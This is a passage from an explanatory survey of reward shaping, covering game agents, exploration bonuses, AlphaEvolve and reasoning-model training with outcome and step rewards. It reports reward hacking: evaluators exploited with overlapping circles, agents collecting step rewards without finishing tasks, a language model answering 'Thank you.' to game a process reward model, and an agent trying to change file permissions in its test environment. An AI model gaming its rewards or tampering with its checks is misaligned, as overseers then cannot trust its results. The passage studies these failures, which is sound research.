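With τ at 0.3, a hero that earns a reward of 1 keeps 0.76, and each teammate gets 0.06. With τ at 1, each of the five heroes gets 0.2. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so the agents first learned from the effects of their own actions and later worked to increase the whole team's reward.

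Every reward except the one for winning shrank as the game went on. After T minutes, the program multiplied each of these rewards by 0.6^(T/10), because heroes become stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. Destroying a barracks was worth 6 at the start, which was more than winning, but only about 1.3 (6 × 0.6³) after 30 minutes.

Even then, these rewards could outweigh a quick victory. Suppose a team could win at once after 30 minutes, or first destroy four barracks that it does not need to destroy. The barracks are worth about 5.2 in total. Winning earns 5 and losing costs 5, so without discounting or other rewards, destroying the barracks first pays if

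5.2 + 5p − 5(1 − p) > 5

where p is the chance of still winning afterwards. This holds whenever p is above about 48 per cent. A quick win is therefore a bypass of the kind that step rewards discourage. Discounting works in the other direction, and early in training OpenAI Five did win quickly, in under 20 minutes, when it gained an early advantage.

OpenAI Five played differently from human players. Early in training, it preferred large group fights to gathering resources, and it kept much of this style as it improved. People usually assign each hero to an area of the map and seldom change this, but OpenAI Five moved heroes between areas much more often, even though its rewards included a penalty for being in the wrong lane. It also used up items and slow-recharging abilities more readily, while people tend to save them for a better opportunity.

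Human players are often cautious when a hero has little health left, whereas OpenAI Five seemed to judge precisely when an attack was still worth the risk. Its rewards did not specifically encourage such attacks. The health formula penalized damage more heavily when a hero had less health left. Falling from full health to half reduced the reward by about 0.56, and falling from half to nothing reduced it by about 1.44, on top of the penalty for dying. The agents presumably learned to risk these losses when an attack brought enough reward to make up for them.

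These descriptions draw on comments from human players. Berner and colleagues caution that the agents' style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the step rewards probably influenced it. The differences are also less specific than Move 37, since they concern how often and how readily the agents did things that human players also do.

Fixed scripts, as well as the reward list, limited what OpenAI Five could discover. The scripts chose which items it bought and in what order it improved its abilities, so it could not find a new approach to either. Berner and colleagues believe it could have played better without the scripts. But when they gave the agents control of a new action, the agents sometimes quickly learned never to use it and so missed the rare situations where it would have helped.

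The robot arm that flipped a Lego brick also did something nobody had specified, but it did so because of an error in the reward for an intermediate step, and the flip was useless. OpenAI Five's unusual habits, by contrast, were part of a style of play that won games.

### Searches scored on finished programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for new strategies in mathematics and computing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of computer programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The process then repeats with the new population.

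The evaluator scores only finished programs, so AlphaEvolve can use any method that produces a good result. But these scores are usually more informative than a win or a loss, because a program that does slightly better than its predecessors gets a slightly higher score. The search can therefore build on small improvements without anyone specifying the steps in advance.

Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain problems. One problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. Another, MAX-k-CUT, is to divide a network into groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups.

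The evaluator checks each discovery first, but only against the conditions it was written to test. Suppose the task is to fit circles into a square, and the score is the sum of their radii. If the evaluator accepts tiny overlaps to allow for rounding errors, the search can raise its score slightly by making every circle overlap a little. A person can catch this by checking the best arrangement with exact arithmetic. When a program finds part of a proof, someone has to check the whole argument, including that part.

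People also do much of the score design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and "reward landscapes" that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The experts adjusted the scoring after seeing what the search produced, though they didn't prescribe the steps of a solution. This resembles the trial and error designers use to tune step rewards, and makes it harder to credit a discovery to the search alone.

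Others have since built similar systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmark problems, but the comparison used AlphaEvolve's published results, and the two systems were not run under the same conditions. In tests that did use the same conditions, CodeEvolve beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. CodeEvolve is open source, so other researchers can repeat the tests. A higher score means a better solution, but not necessarily one that uses an idea that would surprise an expert.

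### Comparing the rewards

Comparing AlphaGo with OpenAI Five doesn't show that an agent must be rewarded only for the outcome to produce something like Move 37, because the systems differ in too many other ways.

| System | Rewards | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Win or loss | Expert games, self-play, search |
| AlphaGo Zero | Win or loss | Self-play, search |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Hidden or seen on each step, with a penalty for leaving the area | Self-play, varied surroundings |
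| OpenAI Five | Win or loss and twenty step rewards | Self-play, scripts for some decisions |
| AlphaEvolve | Score of the finished program | A trained language model, experts who refined the scoring |

Search alone could explain part of the difference. AlphaGo examined possible continuations before each move, so it could find a good move even if its model of human play gave that move a very low probability. OpenAI Five chose its actions directly from its neural network. The systems also used different amounts of computing, as OpenAI Five's network was 20 times larger than AlphaGo's and trained for 25 times as long. Unlike many practical tasks, all these tasks have goals that a program can check, which makes it easier to do without step rewards.

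Even surprising strategies are hard to compare across games. In Go, a single original move can stand out because experts have studied similar positions for centuries, but an equally original choice in *Dota 2* might go unnoticed among the thousands of small actions in a game.

Berner and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, a small experiment in which they trained *Dota 2* agents only on wins and losses. These agents scored 155 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. The team was surprised that they did so well, since a program with hand-written rules scores only about 105. However, they needed far more training data than similar agents rewarded for intermediate steps. The agents trained only on wins and losses played less effectively at the start of a game but learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

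The experiment shows that agents could learn competent play without the step rewards, at least at this level. It doesn't isolate the effect of removing those rewards, because Berner and colleagues also gave the agents a time horizon of one hour instead of three minutes, so that they would take account of a distant win. The researchers compared skill and watched some games, but they did not measure how original the play was. Zhai and colleagues' grid experiments could show whether milestone rewards made the agent miss a shortcut, but on a small grid the researchers already know where the shortcut is.

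None of these experiments varies only the step rewards and measures how novel the resulting strategies are. To do so, researchers could train several agents on each set of rewards, with the same algorithm, computing power and discount factor. They could then count the moves to which a model of human play assigns a very low probability, the measure AlphaGo's engineers used for Move 37. They would also have to check that those moves improved the agent's chances of winning, because an untrained program also makes many moves that a human would be unlikely to choose.

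## Can useful step rewards be found without a designer naming the steps?

Useful step rewards can be found without a designer naming the steps. A program can reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, treat whatever the agent reached as if it had been the goal, search for the rewards that lead to the best outcomes, or have a language model write the rewards. Agents trained in these ways have found strategies that nobody had listed. They can still miss others, because most of these methods need some measure of progress, and a good strategy can score badly on it.

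### Rewards for unfamiliar states

The simplest novelty reward for reaching a state shrinks each time the agent visits that state. In a small maze, the program can store the number of visits to each state in a table. In a video game, almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so nearly every screen would have a count of zero and look equally new.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen something similar. A model gives each screen a probability, based on the screens so far, and the program checks how much that probability rises after the model sees the screen once more. If ρ is the probability before and ρ′ the probability after, the pseudo-count is

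N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The formula comes from treating ρ as N/n and ρ′ as (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of observations. If one more look raises the probability from 2 to 3 per cent, N is about 1.9, as though the agent had seen the screen twice. If it rises only from 2 to 2.1 per cent, N is about 20. The agent then receives a bonus of

0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

which is 0.5 for something completely new, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred.

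Bellemare and colleagues tested the bonus, which contained no information about keys or doors, on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero in the game and never reached most of the 24 rooms on the first level. With the bonus, an agent learned to move reliably through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run later scored 6,600 points consistently.

Prediction error can also measure novelty, because neural networks make larger errors on inputs unlike those they have trained on. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers, and the agent receives a bonus equal to the size of the second network's error. The bonus shrinks as the agent sees more screens of the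 same kind.

| Rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Average score |
|---|---|
| Game score only | 2,497 |
| Game score plus the random-network bonus | 8,152 |
| Game score plus a bonus for failing to predict the next screen | 400 |
| Average human player, for comparison | 4,753 |

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no reward for points. One run still found 21 rooms, and in four of five runs the best score was 6,700. These agents picked up keys because keys open doors to new rooms. A designer would normally have listed picking up a key as a step and rewarded it.

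The size of the improvement over earlier bonuses is less certain. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses on the same underlying agent. The older pseudo-count bonus reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames and matched the newer methods. The comparison left out techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with their bonus, and most of their experiments ran for almost ten times as many frames.

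Novelty rewards work in this game because new rooms tend to lie on the way to the goal. In the twenty-choice lock, every wrong sequence is as new as the right one. A novelty reward would at best stop the agent from repeating sequences, which would reduce the average number of attempts from about a million to about half a million.

### Agents that seek out noise

The agent that scored 400 points received its bonus for failing to predict the next screen. In this version of the game, the program sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. The agent went back and forth between two rooms, where its predictions kept failing, and did worse than an agent with no bonus.

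Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in a maze containing a television whose channel the agent could change. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

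The random-network bonus avoids the trap at the edge of the room because the first network always gives the same numbers for the same screen, so the second network can learn them with practice. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that agents using visit counts also reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but that counting is not feasible where there are too many unique states. If a television never repeated an image, each image would have a count of zero.

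Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another remedy in 1991: rewarding the agent for improvements in its predictions rather than for its errors. Watching static doesn't improve the predictions, so the agent gets no reward for it. Burda and colleagues considered such measures too computationally demanding to use on a large scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new version of the idea but still describes robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

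*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats watching the television as reward hacking and suggests using the prediction error as a potential. The agent then gains reward when it starts watching, because the error rises. It earns nothing more while it keeps watching, and it loses that reward when it looks away.

Rewarding novelty can lead an agent away from the task even without noise. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected the points it could reliably reach, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that such dangerous situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach and survive, and so were rare in the agent's experience.

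Their agent also rarely found the strategy needed to finish the first level. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door but works only once, and the last room lies behind two locked doors. The player therefore has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn points immediately. The agent's bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points. One run did visit all 24 rooms and pass the level once. Saving keys, like taking the bypass that skips every milestone, is rewarded only at the end and requires the agent to give up earlier rewards.

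In these methods, the designer doesn't list the steps but still influences which differences count as new. Bellemare and colleagues' program, for example, converted each screen to a 42-by-42-pixel grey image before estimating its novelty. A change too small to show up in that image could not earn a bonus, even if it mattered in the game.

### Searching without aiming at the goal

In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the goal from the rewards. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method keeps the networks whose robots finish closest to the exit and makes altered copies of them. In a deceptive maze, the real route first leads away from the exit, so this method favours robots in a dead end right next to the exit over robots on the real route.

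Novelty search keeps the networks whose robots finish furthest from where others have finished. A network's score is the average distance between its robot's final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, including some saved from earlier robots. Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, finishing there no longer scores well. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3.

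Lehman and Stanley chose to compare the robots' final positions, which suits a maze because the exit is a position. If they had compared average speeds, the search could have produced many different speeds without any robot reaching the exit. When they opened the maze's outer wall, novelty search rarely succeeded, because the robots could find endless new positions outside.

An agent that reaches a promising position once may not be able to get back there. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by keeping an archive of the situations the agent has reached and how it reached them. Go-Explore picks a situation from the archive, returns the agent to it, and lets the agent explore from there, usually with random actions. It adds new situations to the archive and replaces old entries when it finds a better way to reach the same place. In *Montezuma's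 Revenge*, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without any knowledge specific to the game.

The earlier example of a five-move bypass shows why returning helps. An agent that had to make all five moves in one attempt needed about ten billion tries. If it can restart from the furthest point it has reached along the bypass, it needs about 500. The program has no way to identify that point, but if it chooses at random among 1,000 archived states, it needs about 500,000 tries. That is still 20,000 times fewer than making all five moves in one attempt, and it doesn't require the designer to know that the bypass exists.

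The program now finds useful moves by chance, and the archive saves them. Go-Explore made its largest gains by restoring saved states of the game, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible with a real robot. The program also has to decide when two situations are the same. If it groups them too broadly, it may discard the one that leads to the bypass, and if it separates them too finely, it uses its tries on the near-copies that fill the archive.

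### Treating a failure as a success at something else

Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for agents that receive the goal as part of their input. Suppose a robot arm should push a puck to point A, but the puck stops at point B. The attempt receives no reward. The program then stores the attempt a second time with B as the goal, and this copy counts as a success. From many such records, the agent learns which movements send the puck where, and eventually it can push the puck to A.

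In one test, the agent saw a row of zeros and ones and could flip one digit at a time to match a target row. It received a reward only for a complete match. Without relabelling, the agent could solve only rows of up to about 13 digits. With relabelling, it solved rows of 50 digits, which have more than a thousand trillion possible settings.

An agent can learn from any way of moving the puck, including one that nobody expected, because relabelling does not prescribe a route. But the designer has to be able to describe a failure as achieving a different goal, and what the agent learns from it has to carry over to the original goal. In the lock example, an agent trained with relabelling could learn to enter any sequence on request without learning which one opens the lock.

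Luck can also mislead the agent. If the puck reached B only because it bounced off a loose screw, relabelling still rewards the push for reaching B, even though the same push would usually fail.

### Rewards found by trying them out

Instead of choosing a general rule such as novelty, a designer can let a program try out many reward functions and keep the one that leads to the best outcome. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out this approach formally. They separate the designer's goal, which they call fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. The best reward function is

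r\* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens to an agent that learns from reward r, F(h) is how well this history meets the designer's goal, and E is an average over the environments the agent might face.

If the agent could always learn the best policy in time, the designer's goal would be the best reward. Real agents have limited time and make mistakes, and a different reward can make up for that. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three corridors for 10,000 steps. It could see a worm only when it was in the same square. After the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves with a model that did not track where it had already looked and kept predicting worms where the bird had found them before.

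| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| No reward, so that the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found by the search | 408.7 |

With a reward only for eating, which was exactly what the designers wanted, the bird usually got stuck. The best reward was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took two steps ago earns 0.49, more than three times the reward for eating. The bird therefore kept moving through all the corridors and ate the worms it came across. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies alone, could not have produced this lasting change.

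In a second experiment, an agent could get food by opening either of two boxes and eating before the food escaped. An open box closed at random, after ten steps on average. With the best reward based only on eating, the agent mostly waited beside one box. The best reward overall also favoured opening boxes, and the agent learned to run back and forth between them and eat from both. The agent got no reward for the trip itself. The researchers had set the closing rate to make running back and forth worthwhile, so the strategy didn't surprise them.

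Some of the rewards in the search made agents open boxes even more often but neglect to eat. A designer who had picked one of these by hand would have repeated the mistake made with the soccer robot that kept touching the ball. The search rejected these rewards because it scored every reward by how much food the agents ate. This method can't screen out bad rewards if the measure of the outcome is wrong, as with the dirt sensor on Osei's cleaning robot.

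The search also took a lot of computation and was limited to features that people had chosen. For the boxes, the program evaluated about 54,000 reward functions, all built from whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open. For the bird, the designers supplied the measure of how recently the bird had taken an action because they expected rewarding it to encourage exploration. The search then found how much weight to give that measure.

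Later methods adjust the step rewards while the agent learns. Bahrpeyma classes them as bi-level shaping because they have two loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns from the outcome reward plus the step rewards. In the outer loop, the program changes the step rewards to improve the outcome. In Yujing Hu and colleagues' 2020 version, the designer suggests a step reward, and the program learns a weight for it in each situation. Hu and colleagues reported that the program learned to use helpful suggestions and to ignore harmful ones, or even reverse them with a negative weight.

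Such a method could undo a designer's preference for a known route. In the earlier example with three milestones, the bypass earns less total reward than the known route at a weight of 1 per milestone, but more at 0.5. The program can learn that the lower weight is better only if an agent takes the bypass, because the known route leads to an outcome of 10 at either weight.

Researchers who train language models also judge steps by their outcomes. Yang and colleagues describe methods that score a reasoning step by the final answers it leads to.

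### Rewards written by language models

A language model can propose milestones because its training text includes many descriptions of how people do things. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented Eureka, a system in which a language model is given the code of a simulated task and writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains an agent with each one, gives the model the results, and prompts it to write improved versions of the best. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

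Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka's rewards with the human experts' rewards. Many were only weakly correlated with the experts' versions, and a few of the best were negatively correlated, so Eureka was not just repeating them. It could depart from the experts' rewards because it tested its own proposals, which required training agents on a large number of candidates.

Wang and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a language model gets only a few attempts to write a reward function. One of its reward functions for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so ten steps earned as much as a typical bonus for picking up the key. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5 per cent of the time, a failure the researchers call reward flooding. In another common failure, the model's code didn't match the program it was written for, for example because it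 mixed up the numbers that stand for different actions.

To repair such faults, they first trained an agent for 500 episodes and compared its average reward with its success rate. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, the program warned the language model that the agent might be collecting step rewards without finishing the task. If both figures were below 0.1, it warned that the step rewards might be too weak. The model then revised its code, up to three times, before the full training run. Knox and colleagues recommend comparing the shaped return with the true one, and the first warning automates that comparison.

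| Task | No step rewards | Language model, one attempt | Language model, after diagnosis | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, eight by eight | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The figures are average success rates over ten training runs. In KeyCorridor, where the agent also has to find a key and open a door, the repaired rewards worked much better than rewards written by people, although the results varied widely between runs. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no step rewards. Both are mainly navigation tasks in which an unaided agent already succeeds fairly often, so it has less to gain from guidance.

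Further tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that diagnosing the language model's own code mattered less than the table implies, and that a general list of common mistakes accounts for much of the improvement. When the model saw the training results but no warnings or advice, the success rate was 68.6 per cent in DoorKey and 11.5 per cent in KeyCorridor. When it also got the list, but still no diagnosis, the rates were 87.6 and 70.7 per cent.

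They then gave three language models the list and a full description of the task from the start, and measured the effect of revision. In KeyCorridor, revision raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 84.2 to 99.9 per cent but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 52.1 to 46.5 per cent. None of the six differences they measured was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The diagnosis can also do harm when it doesn't suit the task. Wang and colleagues tried it on simulated running and hopping robots, which earn reward for moving forward and have no final goal. The program recorded a success rate of zero and a high reward, so it flagged a problem every time, and the language model removed useful parts of its reward function. The hopping robot ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 when it was trained on the task's ordinary reward for the same number of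 episodes.

A language model's milestones come from human text, so they are likely to resemble those a person would choose. That was a great advantage in DoorKey. Wang and colleagues also tried the random-network bonus, which contains no knowledge of keys or doors, at three strengths. With the weakest bonus, the agent solved a five-by-five version of the task, but on the eight-by-eight grid none of the three raised the success rate above 1 per cent. However, a language model's milestones would steer the agent away from an overlooked gap in the wall, just as a human designer's would.

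## What happens when a language model is rewarded for its steps?

A language model rewarded for its steps often learns faster than one rewarded only for right answers, but it also tends to learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem. Partly for that reason, DeepSeek trained its best-known reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, mainly by rewarding right answers. But a model learns nothing from these rewards when all its attempts fail. Researchers also disagree about whether such rewards produce new ways of reasoning or only make the model better at using the ones it already had.

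### Learning from a group of attempts

Training starts from a base model, which has learned from a large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The program gives the model a problem, such as a question from a maths competition, and the model writes several solutions. The solutions differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A checker gives 1 to every solution with the right final answer and 0 to the others. For programming problems, the checker runs the code on a set of tests.

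The program then compares the attempts with one another. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each attempt by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then makes the model more likely to write the tokens in the right solutions and less likely to write those in the wrong ones.

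Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution becomes more likely, and a good first step in a wrong solution becomes less likely. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, because good steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones. With a reward for each step, training could separate good steps from bad ones in fewer attempts.

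### When every attempt fails

If all eight solutions are wrong, they all score 0 and the average is 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight are right, but then the model has little left to learn.

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts fails all eight attempts about 92 per cent of the time. With 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, it still fails them all about 85 per cent of the time. The twenty-choice lock poses the same difficulty, although the base model's guesses are much better than random.

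Yang and colleagues note that developers commonly set the discount factor to 1 for language models. Potential-based step rewards then change the total for every attempt at a problem by the same amount, provided the potential at the end is zero, so eight failures still have equal totals. A designer who wants the model to learn from those totals has to rank some failures above others, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that the best behaviour stays the same.

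Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for fixing it, plus 0.1 for editing a file and 0.1 for running the tests. All eight attempts fail, but four earn both small rewards. Those four score 0.2 and the others 0, so their advantages are 1 and −1 respectively. The model can now learn to edit files and run tests.

Making the points smaller doesn't help in this case. If they were worth 0.001 each, the standard deviation would shrink in the same proportion and the advantages would still be 1 and −1. The size of the points matters only once an attempt succeeds. If one of the four busy attempts had repaired the fault, it would have scored 1.2, for an advantage of about 2.6. The other three busy attempts would have had an advantage of about −0.07, and the idle ones about −0.6. The small points therefore have the most influence on problems where none of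 the model's attempts succeed.

### Software repairs that never came

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a language model to fix faults in real software projects. The model had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. It typed commands into a sealed copy of the project and read the results, repeating this until it submitted a repair. The project's tests then determined the reward. Verma trained the model on about 280 such tasks, in six runs.

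| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward only for passing the tests | Collapsed within about 30 training steps |
| 2 | Limits on how fast the model could change | Survived, but unsteadily |
| 3 | Stronger limits | Steady, but the reward fell |
| 4 | Points for activity, and a different way of averaging over tokens | First stable reward, but overfitted early |
| 5 | More tasks and a constant learning rate | Collapsed after about 20 steps |
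| 6 | Slower learning, stronger limits and at most ten turns | Stable to step 146, but no more faults fixed |

In the first run, nearly every group of attempts failed completely. The model's output shrank to about four tokens, far too few for a repair. The later runs gave points for the length of the output, the number of commands and any changes to the code. These points gave failed attempts different scores and kept training going. But in the last run only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test. If every attempt had that chance of passing, about two in three groups of eight would contain no pass.

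The last run shows that step rewards can keep training going for a long time while the model gets no better at the task. Verma concludes that the points rewarded activity instead of repair and that the model learned to look busy, but the figures support only part of this. The average reward in that run, which included the points for activity, fell from about 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146. A model that had become much busier should have earned more.

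The six runs also can't show how much the points contributed. Verma's rule was to change one thing per run, but the fourth run changed both the averaging and the rewards, and the sixth changed several settings. All the results come from one author and one model. Verma lists other possible causes of the failure, including the small number of tasks and a model too weak for repairs that span a whole project.

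A common safeguard is to reward good habits only when the final result is correct, so that an agent gains nothing from them in failed attempts. Verma recommends such a gate for agents with several rewards, after seeing one run's reward climb for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. The gate doesn't help with the software repairs, however, because eight failed attempts would all score 0 again.

Verma's logs show that the agent also tried to change file permissions, which could have damaged the test environment or allowed the agent to tamper with it. The agent is rewarded for passing tests by any method, so Verma advises designers to filter its commands as well.

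Verma proposes replacing the points with feedback from a stronger model. The weaker model still makes its own attempts, but at each token the program compares the two models' probabilities and moves the weaker model's closer to the stronger model's. The weaker model can then learn from a failed attempt, provided the stronger model gives higher probabilities to better choices. Verma had not shown that this works for software repair. A trial on school maths tested the training setup, but the two models were already about equally good at those problems, and the gain was too small to be meaningful.

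### Who decides whether a step is good?

It is easy to program a reward for running tests, but nobody can write a formula for a good step in a proof. Researchers therefore train process reward models, which read the problem and the working so far and score the latest step. Training these models requires many labeled examples of steps.

People produced the earliest large sets of labels for steps. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers for school maths problems. Both led to similar numbers of right answers, but models given feedback only on answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people judge the steps of many solutions and released about 800,000 of the labels.

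Peiyi Wang and colleagues' Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, labels steps automatically instead of using people. It stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and labels the step with the share of those attempts that reach the right final answer.

Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. When it adds them one by one, it makes slips and gets the right total in two of eight attempts. In one solution, it instead writes the list again in reverse order underneath the first. The two lists form 100 pairs that each add up to 101, so the total is 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050, but a labeller who doesn't know this trick might mark the step as wasted effort. If the model uses the pairs to reach 5,050 in six of eight completions from that step, the step gets a label of 0.75. Nobody has to expect or understand the step, because its label depends only on how often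 those completions reach the right total.

On easy problems, this label also rewards useless steps. If a model already gets a problem right in six of eight attempts and begins by restating the question, that step gets 0.75. Amrith Setlur and colleagues' *Rewarding Progress* (2024) therefore rewards the change in the success rate. Restating the question then earns 0, and writing the list backwards earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. This change is a potential-based step reward, with the success rate as the potential. Over a whole solution, the changes add up to the final result minus the success rate at the start. Used individually, they can still credit a good step in an attempt that later went wrong.

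This method rewards a step only if the model can finish the solution from there. If the model never finds the pairs, all eight completions fail and the reversed list gets 0, however clever it was. Setlur and colleagues use a different model to finish the solutions, and it may be able to use a step that the first model can't. But if no completion ever succeeds, every step gets 0 and training stalls as before.

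Estimated labels are also noisy. With eight completions and a true success rate of one half, the estimate is typically off by about 18 percentage points. A wrong step can get a high label if the model usually corrects it later or guesses the answer. Yang and colleagues cite research that found these labels were often worse than labels from people, and that combined the two kinds to improve them. Estimating labels also takes a lot of computation, since labelling ten steps with eight completions each requires generating 80 completions.

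In 2025, Zeyu Jia and colleagues proved that if the training data already include enough good behaviour, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that grows like a power of the number of steps. That assumption fails for the twenty-choice lock and for software repairs that the model almost never gets right, which are the cases where designers most want step rewards. Jia and colleagues also proved that the change in the expected result at each step can serve as an ideal reward for that step, whichever policy finishes the attempt.

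### Adding up step scores, or taking the lowest

A model that scores steps well can still make a bad reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained a process reward model on Lightman's human labels, then used it to train three small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 maths problems. When they added up the scores for the steps in a solution, as reinforcement learning normally does with rewards, the training collapsed by its 25th step. By its 80th step, the model did worse on maths tests than before training.

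The problem came from how adding up the step rewards spreads credit over an attempt. For example, a solution might have three planning steps that sound sensible, followed by two steps of faulty calculation. This example is invented, but Cheng and colleagues observed the same pattern.

| Step | Score | Sum of this score and later ones | Lowest of this score and later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
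| Plan | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Calculate | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Calculate | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Summing the step scores in this attempt encourages the first two planning steps and discourages calculation, even though the plan led to a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues' model learned to plan without solving the problem. Summing also rewards length, since three excellent steps scoring 0.9 each add up to 2.7, while ten mediocre steps scoring 0.6 each add up to 6.

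Cheng and colleagues instead gave each step the lowest score from that point on, and gave nothing to steps after the worst one. In the example, all five steps lead up to the worst score, so the model becomes less likely to write any of them. An extra step can no longer raise the total. In practice, they used a smoother version that gives most of the weight to the lowest score.

The change postponed the gaming but didn't prevent it. At about training step 270, the process score rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. A process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored the pleasantry with no information about whether a solution would follow. This happened in every run that used only step scores. Another version of the program mistakenly penalised solutions with many steps, so the model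 learned to put its whole solution into one very long step.

Adding a few outcome rewards worked better. In these runs, the program also checked the final answer for a tenth of the problems.

| Rewards | Average test score, 7B maths model | Average test score, 7B general model | Average test score, 1.5B maths model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| Right answers only | 48.3 | 43.8 | 40.6 |
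| Step scores only | 49.3 | 45.6 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, plus right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 |

Models trained with step scores needed only about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as models trained with outcome rewards alone. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of step scores, because Cheng and colleagues report the best version saved during each run, before any later collapse. The 53.3 also depends on one test of 40 questions. Without that test, the three kinds of training for the 7B maths model average between 45.3 and 46.0. On the other two models, the combination stays ahead by more than two points.

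A model can exploit outcome rewards too. In another run with both kinds of reward, the checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions that happened to contain the right answer, and training collapsed within five steps. When the researchers stopped rewarding repetitive text, the model repeated itself in ways their measure didn't detect.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for outcomes

DeepSeek had already tested process reward models on a larger scale and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

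- In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- A trained scoring model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to close the loopholes takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

The company adds that its failure doesn't mean process reward models can't work. Results from Cheng and colleagues a few months later support the third reason but also show that a small share of checked answers can limit the gaming.

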